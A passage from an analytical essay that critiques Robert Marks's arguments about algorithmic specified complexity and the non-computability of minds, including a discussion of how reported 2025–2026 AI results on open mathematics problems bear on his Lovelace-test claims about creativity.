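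Comparing two scores is also difficult. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Ewert and colleagues offer only a lower bound on ASC. They can show that a picture of Rushmore scores at least a certain number of bits, but they can't show that a picture of Fuji scores fewer, because someone might always find a shorter description of Fuji. Shallit suggested compressing both photographs and counting the larger compressed file as having more information. A commenter objected that different compression programs might rank the photographs differently. That is possible, but Shallit was asking for a calculation, and an estimate would have been enough. Marks could have picked two photographs, a chance model, a context and a compression program, and published the two numbers.

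### Salt crystals and proteins

Shallit's other objection was that a high score doesn't imply intelligence, citing salt crystals as a counterexample. The atoms in a grain of salt form a repeating pattern that has a very short description, and a model that placed each atom at random would almost never produce it. The grain therefore has enormous ASC under that model, even though it forms without anyone's help when seawater evaporates.

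Ewert and colleagues anticipate part of this. They answer the worry that anything easy to describe must have a simple natural cause by pointing out that waves don't carve English text on beaches. They add that a short program may take astronomically long to run, so a brief description needn't provide a practical way to make the object. Both points are fair. But they also say that ninety-degree angles are easy to describe and "not typically found in nature", although salt crystals are cubes. Anyone who knows how salt crystallizes can include that in P, and the score then drops sharply. Someone who didn't know would get a high score and couldn't tell from it whether the cause was a designer or chemistry they hadn't learned yet.

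This hardly matters for Mount Rushmore, because everybody knows that people carved it, but it matters a great deal in biology, where the dispute is over what natural processes can do. Ewert and colleagues calculate that proteins able to fold have about 256 bits of ASC, using an estimate that as few as 1 in 10⁷⁷ sequences can fold. Like Dembski's estimate for chains of amino acids, the calculation assumes a uniform distribution, in this case over DNA bases. They say that evolution doesn't work that way and that they are testing only "a simplistic chance model of protein origin".

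### Holloway's defense

Holloway did his doctorate under Marks, and Ewert and colleagues credit him with suggesting compressibility as a measure. A commenter whom Shallit addressed as Eric, apparently Holloway, tried to meet the challenge with a toy mountain, in which lines of blocks, each black or white at random, collide and push one another upward. The context is Logo, a simple programming language for drawing. Drawing a random patch of this mountain takes a Logo program longer than the patch itself, so the patch's ASC is negative. If white blocks on a black background form a large smiley face, a short program can draw it, so its ASC is high.

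The example is sound but limited. It answers another commenter's complaint that the method would rule out Mount Everest, because a random jumble of rock has no short description. But a mountain of solid black blocks would have an even shorter program than the smiley face and score higher. Shallit pointed out that Eric had given no numbers, and that the claim he was supposed to defend was about photographs.

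Eric also argued that ASC has exactly the form of randomness deficiency, an established measure of how far an object differs from a typical product of a given probability model. He is right, and this is a good answer to the charge that the formula is gibberish. *Is Algorithmic Specified Complexity Useless for Analyzing Evolution?* (The Panda's Thumb, 2019) also equates the two in simple cases. However, mathematicians use randomness deficiency to judge whether a probability model fits, and inferring a designer from a bad fit requires a further argument. Eric's practical example was detecting intruders on computer networks, where people already know that intruders exist and roughly what they do.

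Joshua Swamidass, a computational biologist who runs the forum Peaceful Science, wrote a few lines of Python to calculate ASC. He estimated the Shannon information of a text from how often each character occurs, subtracted the text's size when compressed with gzip, and made a small correction for listing the characters. A test passage scored 817 bits. He asked Holloway whether the code was right.

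The code's score also depends heavily on the chance model. In Swamidass's version, 1,000 zeros score 0, because each character in a text containing only zeros has a probability of one. If the characters alternate between 0 and 1, each has a probability of one half and the pattern compresses well, so the score is high. Elsewhere in their discussion, in Peaceful Science's *Eric Holloway*, Holloway conceded that the theory's lack of applications was "a major problem". He denied that this made the theory wrong, and said that people already use many of its ideas without recognizing them as intelligent design.

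Holloway wants to show that natural processes can't produce what ASC measures. He and Nemati published a proof in BIO-Complexity, which The Panda's Thumb describes as the Discovery Institute's own journal, that ASC is conserved. According to The Panda's Thumb, English replied with simple counterexamples and identified errors in the proof. Even a trivial program can raise the score. If it overwrites 1,000 random bits with zeros and P is still a fair coin, ASC rises from about −20 to about 980. Changing P to account for the overwriting makes the zeros certain and removes the gain. But that requires knowing what the process does before calculating ASC, and for evolution that is the question at issue.

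Even a correct conservation theorem might have little to do with evolution. The Panda's Thumb objects that the proofs treat evolution as a function applied to one genome, whereas natural selection acts on the varied members of a population. Selection favors fitter organisms, and nobody has shown that these are easier to describe.

On Peaceful Science, Holloway gave a broader argument about mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one thing from another. He says that determinism and randomness can't generate it and that nature consists of nothing else, so the mutual information we find must come from something beyond nature. The theorems behind his first premise apply to a process that works on one object without access to the other. A camera on a timer, pointed at Mount Fuji, mechanically produces a picture with a great deal of mutual information about the mountain. Genomes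 can similarly gain information about their surroundings through selection, which Marks had accepted in his exchange with Schneider. Holloway could still ask where the information in the surroundings came from, but ASC doesn't help answer that.

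## Objections to the claim that minds do what computers cannot

The first two disputes are about information that Marks believes only a mind can supply. In *Non-Computable You* he argues that no computer could ever be such a mind. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers can only run algorithms.
2. Some things are non-computable, so no algorithm can achieve them.
3. Creativity, understanding and feeling are non-computable.
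4. Therefore no computer will ever have creativity, understanding or feelings.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The halting problem is enough to prove the second premise, but it doesn't support the third, because nobody has shown that people can solve it or any other non-computable problem. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For more than 250 years afterward, no mathematician could say whether a program searching for a counterexample would ever stop.

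Marks has come close to admitting that the third premise is unproved. In the Mind Matters podcast transcript *The Challenge of Definitively Proving Creativity in AI* (2025), he mentions problems that no computer can solve and adds, "that's where the human mind comes in, I believe." He also says that AI's inability to create is evidence that the mind is more than the brain, though "it isn't a proof".

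### Lemons, filing cabinets and flashes of genius

In the book, Marks argues separately that computers cannot feel, understand or create. His example for feeling is the taste of a lemon. You can describe it to a man born without taste or smell, but you can't make him taste it. Marks concludes that no algorithm captures the taste and no programmer could put it into software.

The example shows that descriptions don't pass on experiences, but not that no machine could have them. The man lacks working senses, and no description would supply those, whether or not it was an algorithm. Turing's theorem is also about questions with definite answers, such as whether a program halts, and the taste of a lemon isn't an answer to a question. Computers may well be unable to feel, but the theorem doesn't show this.

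Marks uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room to argue that computers don't understand. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room full of filing cabinets while people slip questions in Chinese through the door. He finds the card that matches each question, copies the Chinese answer from it and passes the copy back. To the people outside, he seems to understand Chinese. Marks says that computers are in the same position, and calls IBM's Watson, which beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, "a humongous Chinese room".

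A common reply to Searle's Chinese room is that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, cards and instructions. Even if Searle is right that there is no understanding, the room still gives good answers by following a procedure, so giving good answers is computable. The thought experiment therefore can't support Marks's further claim that AI will never replace attorneys, physicians or design engineers, because that claim depends on what machines can do.

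On creativity, Marks collects reports of ideas that came suddenly. Carl Friedrich Gauss solved a problem "like a sudden flash of lightning" and couldn't say how he had got from what he already knew to the solution. Paul McCartney woke with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and spent about a month asking people whether they had heard it before.

These stories are good evidence that people can't observe their own creative processes. But we can't observe how we recognize a face either, and Marks lists face recognition among the things people do algorithmically. He also mentions the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who attributed such flashes to the subconscious, but a subconscious process could be an algorithm.

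Marks also writes that "creativity is by definition non-algorithmic". This definition rules out creative machines, but he still has to show that people are creative in that sense, and the stories don't show it.

Mathematics is a particularly awkward example for Marks. He says that "all mathematical proofs are algorithmic", and in principle finding them is too. A program can go through every possible text in order of length and check whether each one proves the theorem. If a proof exists in the chosen formal system, the program will eventually find it, though this could take far longer than the age of the universe. Mathematicians don't work like this, but a task is non-computable only if no computer could do it, however fast, so finding such a proof is not in itself non-computable.

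### Rapaport, Turing and Shallit

One well-known argument does try to prove mathematically that minds outdo machines. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, discusses it in *Will AI Succeed?*. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has a true sentence it can't prove. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that we can nonetheless see that this sentence is true, so our minds can't be machines running such a system. Penrose later made a similar argument in the book that influenced Marks.

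The standard objection is that we know only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove that conditional statement too. Gödel showed that the system can't prove its own consistency, but we can't simply see that a complicated system is consistent either, least of all one that describes our own reasoning. Rapaport reports that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

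Rapaport concludes that there is no reason yet to believe that cognition is non-computable, because only a mathematical proof could show it and none has been accepted. That is a little too strong, since evidence short of proof could still count, and Marks says he has such evidence. Rapaport also concedes that cognition may be too vague for any such proof, and that feelings may be an exception.

Rapaport's example about feelings is a friendly computer with a pressure sensor. If you hit it, it becomes curt, and the next day it complains that you hurt it. Rapaport leaves open whether receiving the sensor's signal would be the machine's pain. Marks would call this mimicry. He says he could easily write a program that prints "I love you!" and a smiley face while the computer feels nothing. Neither example settles whether machines can feel, because nobody can check this from outside. Rapaport was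 writing for a debate with Bringsjord, not answering Marks, but his objection to Penrose applies to Marks to the extent that Marks relies on Penrose.

Marks also responds to Turing's 1950 answer to Ada Lovelace. Lovelace, who wrote programs in the 1840s for a computer that was never built, said the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". By Marks's account, Turing replied that we can't be sure people originate anything either, and that machines often surprised him. Marks says surprise isn't creativity. A program that searches a billion possibilities may surprise its author, who can usually work out afterward why it chose the one it did. Marks is right about surprise, but this doesn't answer Turing's doubt about people. If a composer who has listened to music all her life can still write an original song, we need a reason why a program can't.

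Shallit has defended the idea that the brain is a computer, though in reply to the psychologist Robert Epstein rather than to Marks. Epstein had said that a baseball player catches a fly ball without any algorithm, by moving to keep the ball in a constant visual relationship to its surroundings. Shallit replied in *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016) that this is an algorithm. He argued that anything that stores and processes information is a computer, and that people do both. He added that some people can multiply huge numbers in their heads, but that he knew of none who could factor a 100-digit product of two primes, a task for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

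Marks could accept most of this, since he agrees that people carry out some algorithms. Shallit gives good reasons to think that brains compute, but brains might also do something else. The human calculators seem to have trouble with the same problems as programs, which is some evidence that they work in a similar way. But factoring is computable, even though it is slow, so their trouble with it doesn't directly test Marks's claim.

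### AlphaGo and the Lovelace test

Using AI's failure to create as evidence requires a test for creativity, and Marks uses the Lovelace test. *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from his book, gives Bringsjord's formal version. A program passes if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, rather than a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

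In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts described as unlike anything a human would play. Marks accepts that its programmers probably didn't expect the move, but he says AlphaGo still failed the test because its makers trained it to play Go and it did only that. He says it would have passed if it had beaten everyone at Parcheesi without being programmed to, or had started talking trash to Lee.

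Marks applies a slightly different test from Bringsjord's. Bringsjord's definition depends on whether anyone can explain the output, while Marks's ruling depends on whether the output belongs to the assigned task. A Go program could easily make a move that no one can explain but that is still part of its assigned task.

In a conversation with Marks, printed in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, Bringsjord himself imagined AI researchers objecting that he had called their systems black boxes, so their developers couldn't explain the results. He answered that Go is intrinsically easy because we know an algorithm for perfect play exists, even if running it would take enormous time and energy. But the same is true of finding proofs, so his answer would also disqualify a good deal of mathematics.

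Marks and Bringsjord also disagreed about what would pass. Marks suggested AlphaGo playing checkers without extra programming. Bringsjord said that this would be mere problem-solving and that he would want a novel "of the right type".

The evidence can't settle much until someone says what counts as an explanation. If "training adjusted the program's connections until it played well" is enough, no trained program could pass the test. If the designers have to trace every step, large neural networks may pass easily, then stop counting as creative when researchers develop better tools for studying them. Marks's own version of the test has a similar problem, because one can describe almost any chatbot output as what the chatbot was built to produce, a response to people.

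By 2025 Marks was saying that the Lovelace test had become harder to apply. He told Mind Matters that if a language model produces something nobody intended, you would have to search all its training data to make sure the idea wasn't already there. His guest George Mappouras, who has proposed a rival test, objected that the Lovelace test doesn't specify how much prior information is allowed. He also said the test seems contradictory, since anyone who designed a program to be creative would have intended its creative output. Marks replied that he had no idea how to design such a program, which may be true but doesn't fix the test's definition.

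It is also hard to see how people would meet Bringsjord's definition of creativity. When Lee played Go, he was doing what his teachers had trained him to do. Marks could say that no programmer designed Lee, but then whether a player is creative would depend on where he came from and not on how he plays. Marks also believes in a creator. If that creator designed human minds and knows everything, then the creator can explain every human idea, and nobody is creative by that definition.

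### Open problems as a test

Open mathematical problems avoid some of these difficulties. An answer is either right or wrong, and the training data shouldn't contain a correct one unless mathematicians have overlooked it. In August 2025, *Is AI Truly Creative?*, an article on the Bradley Center's news site Mind Matters, proposed using such problems as a test. Its author writes in the first person, shares Marks's view of the Lovelace test, and may well be Marks, but it is safer to attribute the proposal to his center.

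The author's "undeniable final test" is solving an open problem that has resisted extensive human effort, such as Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis. Settling any of them "without human assistance would be a definitive demonstration of AI creativity." The article concludes more broadly that skeptics "must acknowledge" that an AI is creative once it solves a long-standing problem without human guidance.

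An OpenAI model arguably met the broader condition the following May by disproving a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Mind Matters' *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math*, Marks called the disproof a "jaw-dropping job" and reported OpenAI's statement that the model had worked autonomously. He also pointed out that the exact maximum number of such pairs was still unknown.

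In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 autonomous agents found the solution under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents took 88 hours, according to Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

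How much the AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem owed to people is disputed. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years on the problem, according to Scientific American. A third, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on it for months, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI sent its prompt after hearing about his work, Scientific American also reports. The dispute makes Navier–Stokes a poor test of whether AI can work without human help.

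The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-driven solutions to other longstanding open questions in October. Any solution that the model found without guidance would also meet the broader condition, even if people chose the problem, because choosing a problem can't count as assistance in solving it. The 2025 article's human examples include Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, and both solved problems posed by other people.

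Marks told Mappouras that a program is creative if its output is beyond its programmer's "explanation or intent". A later result from Anthropic's model Claude seems to meet the intent part of this test. In August 2026, Claude tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a known estimate. It tried 650 ideas that failed, while its human supervisors offered little more than encouragement, such as telling it to "keep going", according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*. Claude didn't settle the hypothesis but found a new partial result, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

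On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code, and two organizations that maintain the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Alpöge credits both himself and Claude in his account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out Claude's suggestion of how many times to repeat one construction in a chain, which he thought would astonish other mathematicians.

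Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI couldn't have solved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Claude's failure in August fits this view, though other things changed between August and November. The timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

The Riemann proof doesn't meet the 2025 condition because Claude had substantial human assistance. But the Erdős result seems to meet the broader condition, so AI is creative by the standard his center published.

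### Horizontal and vertical innovation

In his article on the Erdős result, Marks applies a different standard, distinguishing "horizontal" innovation, which combines known ideas in new ways, from "vertical" innovation, which takes raw creativity. The model applied harmonic analysis to a geometry problem, which he calls "a wonderful marriage of ideas" but only horizontal innovation. His examples of vertical innovation are Newton's calculus, relativity, John von Neumann's game theory and Shannon's information theory. He promises to credit AI with vertical innovation when it has "the equivalent of a true flash of genius".

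Marks distinguished between standing on the shoulders of giants and climbing higher in May 2025, three months before the mathematics test (Mind Matters, 2025), so he didn't invent the contrast to escape the Erdős result. But the test his center then published was about solving problems, not founding new fields, and its human examples might not meet the stricter standard. Perelman built on Richard Hamilton's work on Ricci flow, a way of smoothing out curved spaces, and Wiles drew on decades of other people's work on elliptic curves and modular forms.

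Marks's own examples also make the distinction unclear. He classes Robert Kearns's intermittent windshield wiper as horizontal because Kearns combined an annoying wiper with the blinking of an eye. Yet he treats Archimedes's insight in the bath as a flash of genius, although Archimedes combined a crown with an overflowing tub. Marks admits the boundary can be fuzzy. He also doesn't say how anyone would detect a flash of genius in a machine. He relies on people's reports of their own experience but wouldn't accept a chatbot's. Alpöge's description of Claude's suggestion sounds much like the stories in Marks's book, but it only describes how the idea struck Alpöge.

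Other people have set a higher standard for AI since the Riemann proof. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) reports that a fellow researcher told him AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, though he is talking about his colleague, not Marks. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight. It is reasonable to want that from mathematics, but it concerns what readers gain from a proof, and a creative person can write a proof that is unreadable.

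The 2026 results weaken the evidence Marks offered in 2025, when he cited AI's inability to create as a reason to think that the mind is more than the brain. To keep using that evidence, he needs a definition of vertical innovation that includes the work of ordinary mathematicians but excludes these results. The results don't show that computers feel or understand anything. As of early December 2026, Marks doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the autumn results.
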